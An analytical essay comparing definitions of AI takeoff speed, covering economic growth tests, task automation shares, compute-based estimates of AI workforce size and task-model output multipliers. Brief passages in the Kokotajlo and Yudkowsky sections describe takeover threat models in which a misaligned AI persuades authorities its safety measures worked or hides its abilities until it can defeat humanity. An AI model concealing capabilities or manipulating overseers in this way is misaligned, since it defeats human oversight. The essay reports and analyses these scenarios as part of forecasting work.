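Historical growth figures cover whole economies, in which no single technology produced all the growth. A comment under *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, evidently by Christiano, gives an example of what his test requires of AI. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first year in which total output doubles is the one when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Four years before the start of that year, AI was producing about 1% of what people produced, so total output almost doubled over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference, so takeoff just barely counts as slow.

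If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces half as much as people. If we ignore growth in human output, the total has risen by only about 50% over the previous four years, so takeoff counts as fast. AI's growth is no less gradual in this case, since its output is still multiplied by the same number every year.

The comment adds that the economic output of general AI was already more than tripling each year when it was written. Its author had raised his probability of fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, mostly in scenarios close to the boundary. He still expected people and AI to produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone, which would slow takeoff. Another commenter thought this effect was small enough to ignore. After Christiano's debate with Yudkowsky, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Christiano's test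 a 69% chance of coming out slow, about four points lower than before, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

The test also gets harder to pass the sooner superintelligence arrives. If superintelligence is only three years away, weaker AI doesn't have four years in which to double the economy, however useful it is.

### The point of no return may come before growth

Kokotajlo objects to using growth at all. He cares about the point of no return, the time when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. AI's capabilities would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two might depend on different capabilities, and each would follow after its own delay. He thinks anyone who expects them to arrive together has to show that the capabilities are closely related and the delays are similar. He compares forecasting AI from growth figures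 to forecasting fossil fuel use from global temperatures.

He gives several reasons why the point of no return might come first. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could be the power behind a political leader, but it could not profitably replace millions of workers. Speeding up the world economy also means designing products, testing them and building factories, which could take longer than seizing power. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. A misaligned AI may not need to conquer anything, only to persuade the authorities that its safety measures worked and that the people calling for more are paranoid, which some respected humans would probably be saying already. Rival powers might also keep their best AI off the market, so that growth never reflects what it can do.

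None of this shows that faster growth will usually come after the point of no return, and Kokotajlo says it could instead come at the same time or years earlier. His list of scenarios doesn't include probabilities, so it mainly supports his weaker claim that growth is a noisy guide to when people lose control.

He also offers a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. World output only began to grow much faster around 1850. He thinks the question of whose culture would dominate the world was largely settled by then.

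After an exchange with a commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo conceded that the Industrial Revolution supported part of his case less than he had thought. Davidson's table also weakens the precedent, because growth was already speeding up long before 1850. The doubling time fell from 1,055 years in the period ending in 1100 to 539 in the next and 223 in the one after. Even so, a 223-year doubling time means growth of only about 0.3% a year, too slow for anyone alive at the time to notice. The precedent is evidence against a test that requires growth of 5%, but not against the broader idea that output responds to major shifts in power.

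Kokotajlo would define slow takeoff by conditions in the period leading up to the first potential point of no return. Takeoff is slower to the extent that there are smaller failures to learn from, the AI systems are diverse, many people are worried about the risk, many projects share in the progress, and new technology is already making the world strange. He accepts that this definition is imprecise, and would rather sharpen it than use a precise one that misses what matters. But these conditions don't measure takeoff in years, and some could hold without the others. For example, many projects could share in AI progress while hardly anyone worried about the risk.

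Kokotajlo considers the objection that AI can be useful in far more ways than it can cause a catastrophe, so some growth should come first. He replies that growth speeds up only once AI has automated an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and that those tasks might already include enough to make a point of no return possible. By Kokotajlo's account, Christiano still expects growth first because he thinks AI products will take much less time to develop than earlier products did. Firms could then deploy one generation widely in the months or years before a much better one arrives. The two disagree largely about how quickly organisations adopt AI, which neither can settle by argument.

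### Growth may never show up

Yudkowsky goes further than Kokotajlo. In his exchange with Christiano, his central forecast was that growth would stay around 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. He was happy to say that no four-year doubling of output would come first, provided that an AI consuming the solar system within days counts as a doubling. If it does, Christiano's test correctly classes Yudkowsky's scenario as fast. The time growth takes to rise from 5% to 20% would not be a useful measure in this scenario, because everyone would be dead before the faster growth could be recorded.

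His first reason is regulation. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports his view that self-driving cars may still not be on sale to ordinary people when AI ends the world, because the cars need official approval and a catastrophe does not. He also expects governments to obstruct AI that builds houses, because they could already raise output a great deal by opening borders and permitting more building, and they choose not to.

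The second reason is deception. An AI that expects to be able to defeat humanity in a year, and expects people to switch it off if they learn this, would do best to hide its abilities until then. Growth during that year would be lower than the AI could have produced. Regulation and deception would both limit the effects of moderately powerful AI without preventing a catastrophe, so even smooth progress in AI could look from outside like little change followed by sudden, drastic change.

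He also doubts that progress will be smooth, because chimpanzees have nearly all the machinery of a human brain but far less than a proportionate effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI developers will be trying to make every system as useful as they can. If a small change would make a product ten times better, somebody will make that change early. This reply is a good reason to distrust the analogy, but it does not show that useful AI will double world output before dangerous AI exists.

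Christiano accepts part of the point about obstruction. He thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or are prevented from doing so, and then one day change their minds. Predicting a slow takeoff by his test therefore partly means predicting laws and institutions, so two people who agree about the technology could still disagree about whether the test will be met.

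### What price indices can miss

Economists add up the many different goods in world output using their prices, then correct the total for inflation with a basket of typical purchases. Critics of Christiano's test object that this method can hide enormous gains in a few goods. Suppose AI makes half of a $100 basket ten times cheaper and the price of the other half doesn't change. The basket now costs $55, so $100 buys about 1.8 baskets. If the first half becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs about $50 and $100 buys about 2. Measured output is only about 10% higher than in the first case, although one part of the economy is a thousand times more productive.

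This seems about right as a measure of living standards, because people with almost free software still need housing and food. But it could badly mismeasure how strange or dangerous the world has become. If the cheap half includes hacking or weapons design, whether those become ten times cheaper or 10,000 times cheaper could matter more than everything else in the basket.

A comment under *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, evidently by Christiano, raises a related difficulty. It argues that takeoff will probably be fast by some measures of output and slow by others, depending on how much value one puts on AI research compared with other mental work. Research can add little to what people buy this year but be worth a great deal for what it leads to later. The commenter suggests imagining alien accountants who value everything on Earth by its future returns, and thinks a fast takeoff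 is fairly unlikely by their measure. No statistical agency measures output this way, so a definition that depends on it loses much of the appeal of using output.

Economic statistics would miss some activity. An AI that built machines for its own purposes, or manipulated people into helping it without paying them, might barely affect recorded output. New technology can also lower output for a while, because firms spend money on reorganising before they benefit.

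### Why use output anyway?

Davidson accepts several of these problems and calls growth a lagging indicator. He still reports growth figures because output correlates with military power, technological progress and the total productive capacity of civilisation. He also thinks a sharp acceleration would be easy to attribute to AI, because without advanced AI he expects growth to stay steady or slow down, unless there is a breakthrough in something like radical biotechnology. If growth rises sharply and no other cause is evident, most of the rise is probably due to AI.

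Economic output correlated with power when armies and laboratories depended on large economies with many workers. Christiano's argument assumes this correlation will continue, while most of Kokotajlo's scenarios are cases in which it fails. Output is a better guide to power if AI benefits its owners mainly through factories, equipment and sales than if a few copies of an AI can win an election or disable an enemy's networks.

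A stronger defence is that growth can be measured, and Christiano made this argument to Yudkowsky. He said that if money and benchmark scores were the wrong things to watch, Yudkowsky should name something better, and Christiano would be willing to make predictions about that too. Kokotajlo thinks the market value of the leading AI projects would be a significantly better proxy than world output. Market value can change before growth does, because investors pay for profits they expect later, but it also changes with their enthusiasm.

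Some defenders of gradual takeoff prefer to track AI revenue, which they expect to reach tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. A rival view might hold that explosive growth will begin when revenue is somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion a year, with each factor of ten equally likely. If revenue reaches $100 billion without explosive growth, four of the six factors of ten have been ruled out, and the evidence favours the gradual view by three to one. A critic replied that believing in fast takeoff implies nothing about how much other kinds of software will earn first, so there was no reason to spread the prediction evenly over that range.

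Even with perfect statistics, Christiano's test can be settled only late in the process. Three years into a period of 20% growth, nobody could yet say whether the four-year doubling would finish before a one-year doubling began. The test lets forecasters state a disagreement precisely and find out later who was right. A government that wanted a warning would need an earlier indicator, such as growth passing 5%, and on Kokotajlo's and Yudkowsky's accounts even that could come too late.

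## How many AI workers does each definition imply, compared with human workers?

Unlike the growth definition, the task-share definition sets a minimum size for the AI workforce. In *Takeoff speeds report*, AI counts as having automated a task only if it produces more than all the people now doing that task, including any workers who moved to it because their previous tasks were automated.

This crowding can more than double the work that AI has to do. Suppose 100 people divide their time equally between five tasks, so each task gets the work of 20. AI has to match 20 people to take over the first task. Those 20 then spread out over the other four tasks, so AI has to match 25 people to take over the second, 33 for the third, 50 for the fourth and 100 for the fifth. In total, AI has to do the work of about 228 people to replace a workforce of 100. If AI took over all five tasks at once, or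 if displaced workers simply retired, it would only have to do the work of 100.

At the 20% starting point, the headcount also depends on whose work AI takes over, because Davidson weights tasks by pay. A fifth of the world's pay is about $10 trillion a year, enough to employ 200 million people at $50,000 each or 2 billion at $5,000. At average pay, it would employ a fifth of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers, or about 700 million people.

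### From computing power to headcount

The size of the potential AI workforce comes from a single division:

$$\text{AI workers} = \frac{\text{runtime compute}}{\text{compute needed per worker}}$$

On Davidson's 2023 figure of 10^15 operations a second for a human brain, one AI worker required ten A100 chips. A million A100s would have supplied 100,000 workers, and replacing 3.5 billion people would have taken 35 billion chips.

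The world now has many more and better chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an article from a research institute that tracks AI trends, implies that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 12 million Nvidia H100s by mid-2025. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that rated computing power then grew 2.6-fold in a year, which gives about 31 million H100 equivalents by mid-2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's rated speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second, or about 2 × 10^15, so the whole stock could perform about 6 × 10^22 operations a second.

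Dividing that by Davidson's figure for the brain gives 61 million AI workers, about 2% of the human workforce. But chips that run language models fall well short of their rated speed. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, assumes they reach 5% to 30% of it, which cuts the total to between 3 million and 18 million. However, AI can work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as many as a person with a 40-hour job, which raises the total to between 13 million and 77 million.

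The same article also includes an estimate that doesn't depend on the brain's computing power. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are usually a little shorter than a word. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s for running its models and could generate about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours produces about 240,000 tokens, so OpenAI's output would match the thinking of 80 million people.

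A token from GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, might be worth less than a token of human thought, however. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. On that basis, OpenAI could deploy between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches into a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing by the brain's computing power would give only about 100,000 workers for the same chips. (The article calls this about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but on these figures it is 70 times smaller.)

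If every AI chip in the world supplied workers at the rate of OpenAI's, the mid-2026 stock would supply about 450 million. The results vary enormously with the method:

| Compute per worker | AI workers, mid-2026 | Share of 3.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Brain estimate, chips at full rated speed | 61 million | 1.8% |
| Brain estimate, chips at 5–30% of rated speed | 3–18 million | 0.1–0.5% |
| The same, with AI working 168 hours a week | 13–77 million | 0.4–2.2% |
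| Token estimate, median | 450 million | 13% |
| Token estimate, 90% interval | 26 million–19 billion | 0.7–550% |

Almost all of this spread comes from compute per worker. The number of chips is known much more precisely, and most of the intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of roughly two. The token estimate seems the better guide to current systems because it draws partly on work an AI has done. But that work was software, and AI able to do harder jobs might need far more tokens for each hour of human work it replaces. *Compute as People*, a pseudonymous blog post by caseymilkweed, also used software tasks to convert computing power into labour, but reached a much lower figure. It concluded that there were only enough chips to replace about 1% of the world's knowledge workers, even if language models could do every white-collar task.

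The table also assumes that every chip runs AI workers, but many are used to train new models or select what people see on social media. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that it split its computing power that year about evenly between research and running models. Half of that total is 870,000, nearly twice the 480,000 behind the earlier estimate, and would raise that estimate from 7 million workers to almost 13 million.

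Rated speed is also becoming a worse guide to how many AI workers a chip can support. When an AI agent works through a long task, the chip must hold a lot of earlier text in memory, so memory can limit it more than arithmetic does. Li finds that capacity for this kind of work grew 4.6-fold in a year when rated computing power grew 2.6-fold. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Li's estimate, one of Nvidia's newer chips, the GB300, can by calculation handle eight times as much of this work as the older H200. In a test with a real model, the GB300 reached about half of its calculated throughput.

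*The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) cites an Epoch AI projection that the number of AI chips will double roughly every nine months and reach ten times its 2026 level by the end of 2028. Ten times the token estimate would be 4.5 billion workers, more than the whole human workforce. Ten times the first brain estimate would be 610 million, which may or may not be enough for the 20% starting point, depending on whose work AI took over. So if AI could do all cognitive work in 2028, a chip shortage might delay full automation by several years or not at all. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens already appears to be growing much faster than supply.

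The comparison also depends on whether a forecast counts copies or workers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expects a leading company to be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027, each thinking at 50 times human speed. In thinking time alone, that equals 50 million people working around the clock, or about 200 million working 40-hour weeks. But a million fast thinkers can finish a long chain of reasoning much sooner than 50 million slow ones, who would have to divide it up. A headcount omits this advantage and any difference in the quality of the thinking.

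### Ten billion AGIs

Davidson also proposes an endpoint based on the number of AI workers, the year when there is enough computing power to run 10 billion AGIs. He takes this as the point when AI's combined cognitive abilities significantly exceed humanity's.

Ten billion AGIs would only slightly outnumber the people alive, but a much smaller share of them would be in education or retirement, and they would spend less time asleep or at leisure. If 3.5 billion people work 40 hours a week, they work 140 billion hours in total. Ten billion AGIs running continuously would work 1,680 billion hours, twelve times as many. Davidson also expects AGIs to think faster than people and to save computing power by using smaller models for easier tasks. His claim is about collective ability, but he expects a single system better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks to follow very soon after AI can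 collectively do everything.

In his model, the capacity to run 10 billion AGIs typically arrives less than two years after the first AGI. This is because AI is by then improving both chips and software extremely quickly, and because training AGI takes so much computing power that whoever trains the first one is already close to being able to run a billion.

Going from one billion to 10 billion in two years requires capacity to multiply by a little over three each year. By Li's figures, rated computing power grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 and the work of AI agents grew 4.6-fold, so this last step requires little or no acceleration. The result depends much more on starting with nearly a billion AGIs.

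Davidson gave a lower starting figure in his interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that the chips used to train an AI able to replace all the workers at an AI lab could immediately run 100 million copies of it. The reason he gave was that such an AI learns from millions of days of experience, so it is "kind of obvious that you can run millions". But the number of copies also depends on how long training takes. If an AI gets through 10 million days of experience in a 100-day training run, its chips are handling 100,000 days of experience each day, enough for roughly 100,000 copies. A hundred million copies would require 10 billion days of experience. (Learning from experience takes more computation than just having it, so the true numbers would be somewhat higher.)

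This calculation shows why the two-year result might fail. If AGI takes little compute to train, the chips that trained the first one could run only 100,000 copies, and 10 billion would be 100,000 times as many. Chips used for other purposes would close part of the gap. At 10^15 operations a second each, 10 billion AGIs would need the equivalent of about 5 billion H100s running at full rated speed, roughly 160 times the mid-2026 stock. Without better software, reaching that number of chips at 2.6-fold growth a year would take more than five years.

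That growth might not last either. Epoch AI notes that annual spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion. The leading labs' computing power has been growing about fourfold a year. Once they use most of the world's chips, sustaining that pace would require spending to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI started to accelerate economic growth dramatically. In Davidson's model it does, so the two-year result partly depends on the economic effects that the growth definition measures.

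### Why the growth definition sets no headcount

Defining takeoff as 5% or 20% economic growth doesn't imply any particular number of AI workers, and adding more of them may do little to raise output. Davidson says going from 100 billion to a trillion AGIs might raise output by much less than a factor of two, because physical inputs would still be scarce. In his model, even unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold while technology and physical capital stay the same.

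A fourfold rise in output could still be a slow or a fast takeoff, depending on how long it takes. Spread evenly over ten years, it is growth of about 15% a year, below Davidson's 20%. Over four years it is 41% a year, and over two years 100%. The growth definition is therefore sensitive to how quickly AI workers arrive and how quickly factories and technology catch up. The AI population could multiply tenfold without much effect on growth if the economy was already short of everything except cognitive labor.

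A small AI workforce could also have a disproportionately large effect. Seven million AI workers would be few compared with the world's 3.5 billion human workers, and Epoch AI says they would not be enough to drive explosive growth even if they could fully substitute for people. But frontier AI companies employ only around 10,000 people in total. If 7 million AI workers could do those people's jobs and all worked on improving AI, they might greatly speed up AI progress, which could later raise economic output.

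### Measuring people and AI together

Counting AI workers makes most sense when each one can replace a person. Before AGI, people and AI mostly work together, so Davidson also measures their combined *cognitive output*, which is how fast they make progress in software research, mathematics, strategy, persuasion and other cognitive work. His unit is the remote-worker equivalent. If people and AI together make as much progress on some software in a month as 1,000 people would have made without AI, their output is 1,000 remote-worker equivalents. He specifies remote workers because AI without a robot body cannot do physical labour.

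The AI's *value added* is the ratio of this combined output to what the people would have produced alone. That baseline includes the AI that people were using in 2020, so the ratio reflects only newer systems. Davidson suggests measuring takeoff from when the ratio reaches 2 to when it reaches 10.

Value added is measured in workers, so it doesn't translate directly into speed. Suppose doubling a research team makes it only 50% faster, because the members get in each other's way. AI that makes the original team 50% faster is then worth as much as doubling the team, so its value added is 2.

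Davidson uses a ratio because there is often no fair way to divide the credit. His example is a team of *L* people and *C* AIs whose output is *L* × *C*. Without the people output is zero, and without the AIs it is also zero, so each side could claim all of it. That example is too extreme to have a value added at all, since people alone would produce nothing to compare with. A slightly milder formula works:

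$$\text{output} = L \times \left(1 + \frac{C}{100}\right)$$

With 100 people and no AI, output is 100. Output is 200 with 100 AIs and 1,000 with 900 AIs, so AI's value added rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 10. With 900 AIs, removing the AIs would reduce output by 900, and removing the people would reduce it by 1,000. Measured this way, the two contributions add up to 1,900, almost twice what the team produces.

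Davidson counts it as an advantage that his measure includes this complementarity and doesn't single out one level of ability, such as AGI. But the measure requires estimating what people would have achieved without recent AI, which nobody can observe directly once everyone uses it. AI could add a great deal of value without being able to make its own plans, and Davidson notes that a tenfold increase from such systems may be much less dangerous than one from systems that can.

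### What happens if the people leave?

In a 2026 post on her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra instead defines three thresholds for any sector of the economy by what would happen if either the people or the AI were removed. AI reaches *adequacy* when removing all the people would no longer stop output completely, *parity* when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people, and *supremacy* when removing the people would raise productivity.

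Farming has reached none of these. Cotra thinks yields would fall by well over 90% if farmers gave up their machines, but they would fall by 100% without people, because the machines would stand still. The losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines complement each other. A 90% loss corresponds to a value added of 10, so farm machinery has already achieved in farming what Davidson's endpoint requires of AI in cognitive work, even though the machinery can't farm by itself. AI could likewise complete his whole interval from 2 to 10 before it reached adequacy.

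All three thresholds depend on what AI could produce alone. The loss from removing the people is the joint output minus what AI produces alone, and the loss from removing the AI is the joint output minus what people produce alone. The second loss is larger exactly when AI alone would outproduce people alone, so the joint output drops out of the test for parity. These invented figures show a sector passing through each stage:

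| Stage | People alone | AI alone | Together | AI's value added | Loss without people | Loss without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 100% | 90% |
| Adequacy | 100 | 20 | 1,200 | 12 | 98% | 92% |
| Parity | 100 | 120 | 1,500 | 15 | 92% | 93% |
| Supremacy | 100 | 3,000 | 2,900 | 29 | 3% gain | 97% |

At parity, this sector would still lose most of its output without people. Cotra also expects that people will still be better than AI at many important subtasks at that stage. Parity could therefore come well before AI can do 100% of the tasks in a sector as well as a professional. Supremacy is more demanding than 100% automation, because capable people usually add something even when they aren't strictly needed. AI has reached supremacy in chess, since a human partner can at best defer to the computer on every move.

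Earlier in 2026, Cotra defined the full automation of AI research as the point when firing the leading company's whole technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%. She now places that point somewhat beyond parity. She also warns that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of people who expect powerful AI within a few years.

She expects AI research to reach adequacy within the next couple of years. She would not be totally shocked to learn that it already had, though she thinks that if AI agents took over now, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She expects parity about a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within a year after that. If "a couple" means two, parity would arrive around 2030 and supremacy by about 2031. At parity, she says, there would effectively be millions of researchers working on AI instead of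 thousands.

Unlike the headcount, these thresholds require no estimate of compute per worker and no list of tasks, since a sector can reach parity through better AI, more copies or both. But they are hard to observe. Cotra points out that nobody would hand research over to AI as soon as it could barely do the work, so adequacy will probably pass unnoticed. Parity is nearly as hard to test, because it would mean stopping the people's work and the AI's work in turn and observing the effects.

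She applies the same thresholds to AI production, which covers chips, chip factories, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI. She gives an order of events but no separate dates in the text. She thinks AI that had mastered research would quickly learn the physical skills, and the remaining work would mostly be making enough robots and other machines for it to operate. In an earlier post on Planned Obsolescence, from January 2026, she forecast a related milestone, a population of AIs that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. She thought this might happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

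In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published conversation, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI could become self-sufficient and how many people a nearly self-sufficient AI population would still need. Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median is 50 years. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could do most of the physical work with only thousands of people to help. Lee thinks the number is more like tens of millions, though he admits he doesn't know the exact figure. Even if robots did 99% of a job, he argues, somebody would have to be there for the rest, whether at a mine in Chile or up a telephone pole. AI could still depend on all of those people after it had automated 100% of cognitive tasks.

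## How much does output rise when a given share of tasks is automated?

Davidson's best guesses imply that output would rise between twofold and eightfold if AI took over half the tasks in an economy. He gets this range from a task model, which economists commonly use to study automation. The simplest version has no machines or buildings, and people do every task until AI arrives.

### The task model

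Producing anything takes many different tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. The model represents this with the formula

$$Y = \left(\text{average of } y_i^{\rho} \text{ over all tasks}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here *Y* is total output, *y<sub>i</sub>* is the amount of task *i* that gets done, and ρ (rho) sets how well tasks substitute for one another. More negative values of ρ mean that tasks substitute less well, and Davidson's best guess is −0.5. Every amount starts at 1, so output does too. Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks, cooking and delivery, and people become 100 times better at cooking. Total output rises 3.3 times if ρ is −0.5, about twice if it is −1, and only 1.15 times if it is −5.

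Now let AI take over a share *x* of the tasks. The people who used to do them move to the remaining tasks, so the same workforce covers only 1 − *x* of the original list, and each remaining task gets 1/(1 − *x*) times as much work as before. AI has to match that amount on its own tasks, because otherwise it would not count as having automated them. Every task now produces 1/(1 − *x*), and so does the economy as a whole:

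$$\text{lower multiplier} = \frac{1}{1-x}$$

AI can also do far more of its tasks than people ever did. The upper multiplier assumes that it does an unlimited amount. Because ρ is negative, *y<sub>i</sub>*<sup>ρ</sup> falls to zero as *y<sub>i</sub>* grows, so the automated tasks add nothing to the average. The remaining tasks, a share 1 − *x* of the total, each produce 1/(1 − *x*), which gives

$$\text{upper multiplier} = \left[(1-x)\left(\frac{1}{1-x}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho} = (1-x)^{\frac{1}{\rho}-1}$$

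When ρ is −0.5, the exponent is −3, so the upper multiplier is 1/(1 − *x*)<sup>3</sup>. One factor of 1/(1 − *x*) comes from people moving to the remaining tasks, and the other two come from the abundance of AI work.

| Share of tasks automated | Lower multiplier | Upper multiplier, ρ = −0.5 | Upper multiplier, ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 | 1.56 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 | 16 |

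How close the economy gets to the upper multiplier depends on how many AIs people choose to run.

The last column uses the value of ρ from Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They express it as an elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how readily an economy shifts between tasks when their relative prices change. Their σ is 0.5, and Davidson's is two thirds. They cite studies of how readily firms substitute machines for workers, which typically find values around 0.5, with some estimates as high as 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the value for a fixed set of tasks should be 0.5 or lower, because these estimates already include firms' freedom to automate more tasks. If they are right, Davidson's upper multipliers are too high. Davidson describes his own evidence for his value as only weakly relevant. The choice of value makes little difference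 at 20% automation but changes the result fourfold at 75%.

Even the lower multiplier assumes that displaced workers immediately find other work and are just as productive there. If they retired instead, and AI only matched their old output, total output wouldn't change. The multiplier also assumes that AI is cheap. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than a person would. If the first AI able to do a job costs nearly as much as the worker, automating 20% of tasks could at first raise output by much less than 25%.

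### Why automated tasks shrink as a share of spending

The more AI does of a task, the less the economy spends on it. In the model, spending on a task is proportional to *y<sub>i</sub>*<sup>ρ</sup>, which falls as the amount rises. This table follows an economy in which AI has taken over half the tasks and then does more and more of them, with ρ at −0.5:

| AI output per task, compared with human output per task | Total output (1 before AI) | Share of spending on automated tasks |
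|---|---|---|
| The same | 2.0 | 50% |
| 10 times | 4.6 | 24% |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 9% |
| 10,000 times | 7.8 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 8.0 | 0% |

In the Baumol effect, the price of automated work falls faster than its quantity rises, so most spending goes to the work people still do. *Takeoff speeds report* links this effect to the growing share of spending that goes to education and healthcare, which have been harder to automate.

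Computers show the same pattern. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of American business income paid to computers and other information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. The number of transistors on a chip has grown by a factor of about 50 million over roughly half a century. Businesses use far more computing than they did in 2000 but spend a smaller share of their income on it.

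The table also shows that further progress on the same tasks adds little to total output. Going from 100 to 10,000 times human output on them raises the total by only about 19%. Any large gain after that has to come from automating more tasks.

### The capital bottleneck

Real economies also need machines, buildings and equipment, which economists call capital. For example, building a house takes materials and equipment, however many AGIs are available to design it. Davidson's full model therefore sets aside a fixed share of tasks that only capital can do. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model uses three production functions of this general kind, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research.

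Davidson gives two figures for how far unlimited AGIs could raise output without any new capital. His summary puts the limit at about 6 times, which he calls a "wild guess", and a footnote in his full report puts it at about 4. If capital receives a share α of income and cognitive work becomes unlimited, the formula gives a limit of

$$\alpha^{1/\rho}$$

In the full report's simplified model, capital receives half of income, so the limit is 4 when ρ is −0.5. The limit would be 6 if ρ were about −0.39 or if capital's share were about 41%. Either small change would explain the gap, though Davidson may have reached the two figures in another way. Neither ρ nor capital's share is known precisely enough to choose between 4 and 6.

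The capital limit also greatly reduces the gains from partial automation. These figures keep the amount of capital fixed, give it half of income and use a ρ of −0.5 throughout:

| Share of cognitive tasks automated | Without capital in the model | With a fixed amount of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25–1.95 times | 1.11–1.36 times |
| 50% | 2–8 times | 1.37–2.18 times |
| 75% | 4–64 times | 1.78–3.16 times |
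| 100% | No limit | 4 times |

With world output at $100 trillion, automating 20% of cognitive tasks would then add between $11 trillion and $36 trillion a year. Davidson's simple estimate of $10 trillion is just below that range.

He thinks capital limits research much less. He guesses that unlimited AGIs with no extra equipment would speed up research on AI hardware about 100-fold. Billions of fast, brilliant researchers could get much more out of the same laboratories, but they could not supply everyone with several times as much housing from the same building sites.

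Jones and Tonetti reach a lower limit for output. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that now receive a share *s* of national income, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

They suppose that cognitive work receives a third of income. With σ at one half, infinitely productive AI would raise output by only 50%. If cognitive work instead receives half of income and σ is two thirds, the same formula gives Davidson's factor of 4. Changing only the income share would give a factor of 2, and changing only σ would give a factor of 2.25. So the difference between a 50% gain and a 300% gain comes from two fairly modest disagreements about inputs.

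The 50% figure also excludes any work that displaced workers go on to do. If another third of income goes to physical labour, and everyone who used to do cognitive work moves into physical work and does it equally well, output would double. This is optimistic about how easily an accountant could retrain as an electrician, but it is too pessimistic to assume that displaced workers would never work again.

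The gains are much smaller for a single industry. Software accounts for about 2% of American output, so by Jones and Tonetti's formula, making it infinitely productive would raise output by about 2%. This estimate leaves out any speedup in research that the software might bring.

### One-off gains and lasting growth

All these multipliers apply to the level of output. If AI took over 20% of tasks and then stopped improving, output might end up 25% higher than it would otherwise have been and then grow at its old rate. Growth would be faster only during the transition, by about 2 percentage points a year if the gain took ten years.

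Even a huge rise in output can be followed by slow growth. Jones and Tonetti consider an economy in which machines become infinitely productive at 95% of tasks, but people always have to do the other 5%. By their formula, output rises about twentyfold, and can then grow only as fast as people get better at the tasks they still do. In their main simulations, people improve by 0.5% a year, so growth would end up well below today's rate.

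Growth stays high only if higher output leads to still higher output, which can happen if capital reproduces itself. At present, adding machines soon leaves too few people to work with them. In the simplified version of Davidson's model, doubling capital while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 41%. If machines could do all the work, including making more machines, doubling them would double output, and a shortage of workers would not stop the process from repeating.

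A technical note from Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy now calls itself, gives an example in which producing a dollar of output each year takes two dollars' worth of machines. In such an economy, growth is

$$g = \frac{\text{share of output invested}}{2} - \text{share of machines that wear out each year}$$

Jones and Tonetti assume that people invest 20% of output and that 5% of machines wear out each year. At those rates, the economy grows by 5% a year. If people invest half of output instead, it grows by 20%. These two growth rates are the thresholds in Davidson's growth definition, so even with machines doing everything, takeoff by that definition could depend on how much people save. If machines needed less capital per dollar of output, the economy would grow faster at the same saving rate. According to the note, this feedback does not determine the size of a takeoff by itself,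 because land, energy or materials might run short.

Automating cognitive tasks alone would not create this kind of economy, because people or robots would still have to do the physical work of building the machines.

Faster invention is another route to lasting growth. By the same reasoning as for output, automating half of all research tasks with AI would at least double the research done each year. But the easiest discoveries tend to come first, so progress could slow again. That depends on what Davidson calls *r*, the number of times technology doubles in quality when the total research ever done on it doubles.

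Suppose 1,000 AGIs work on AI software and take a year to double the total research done on it. The next doubling takes twice as much work. If *r* is above 1, the better software lets the same chips do the work of more than 2,000 AGIs, so the second doubling takes less than a year, and each later doubling is faster still. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Davidson's central estimate of *r* for AI software is 1.25, but he considers values from 0.8 to 5, so he can't rule out a slowdown.

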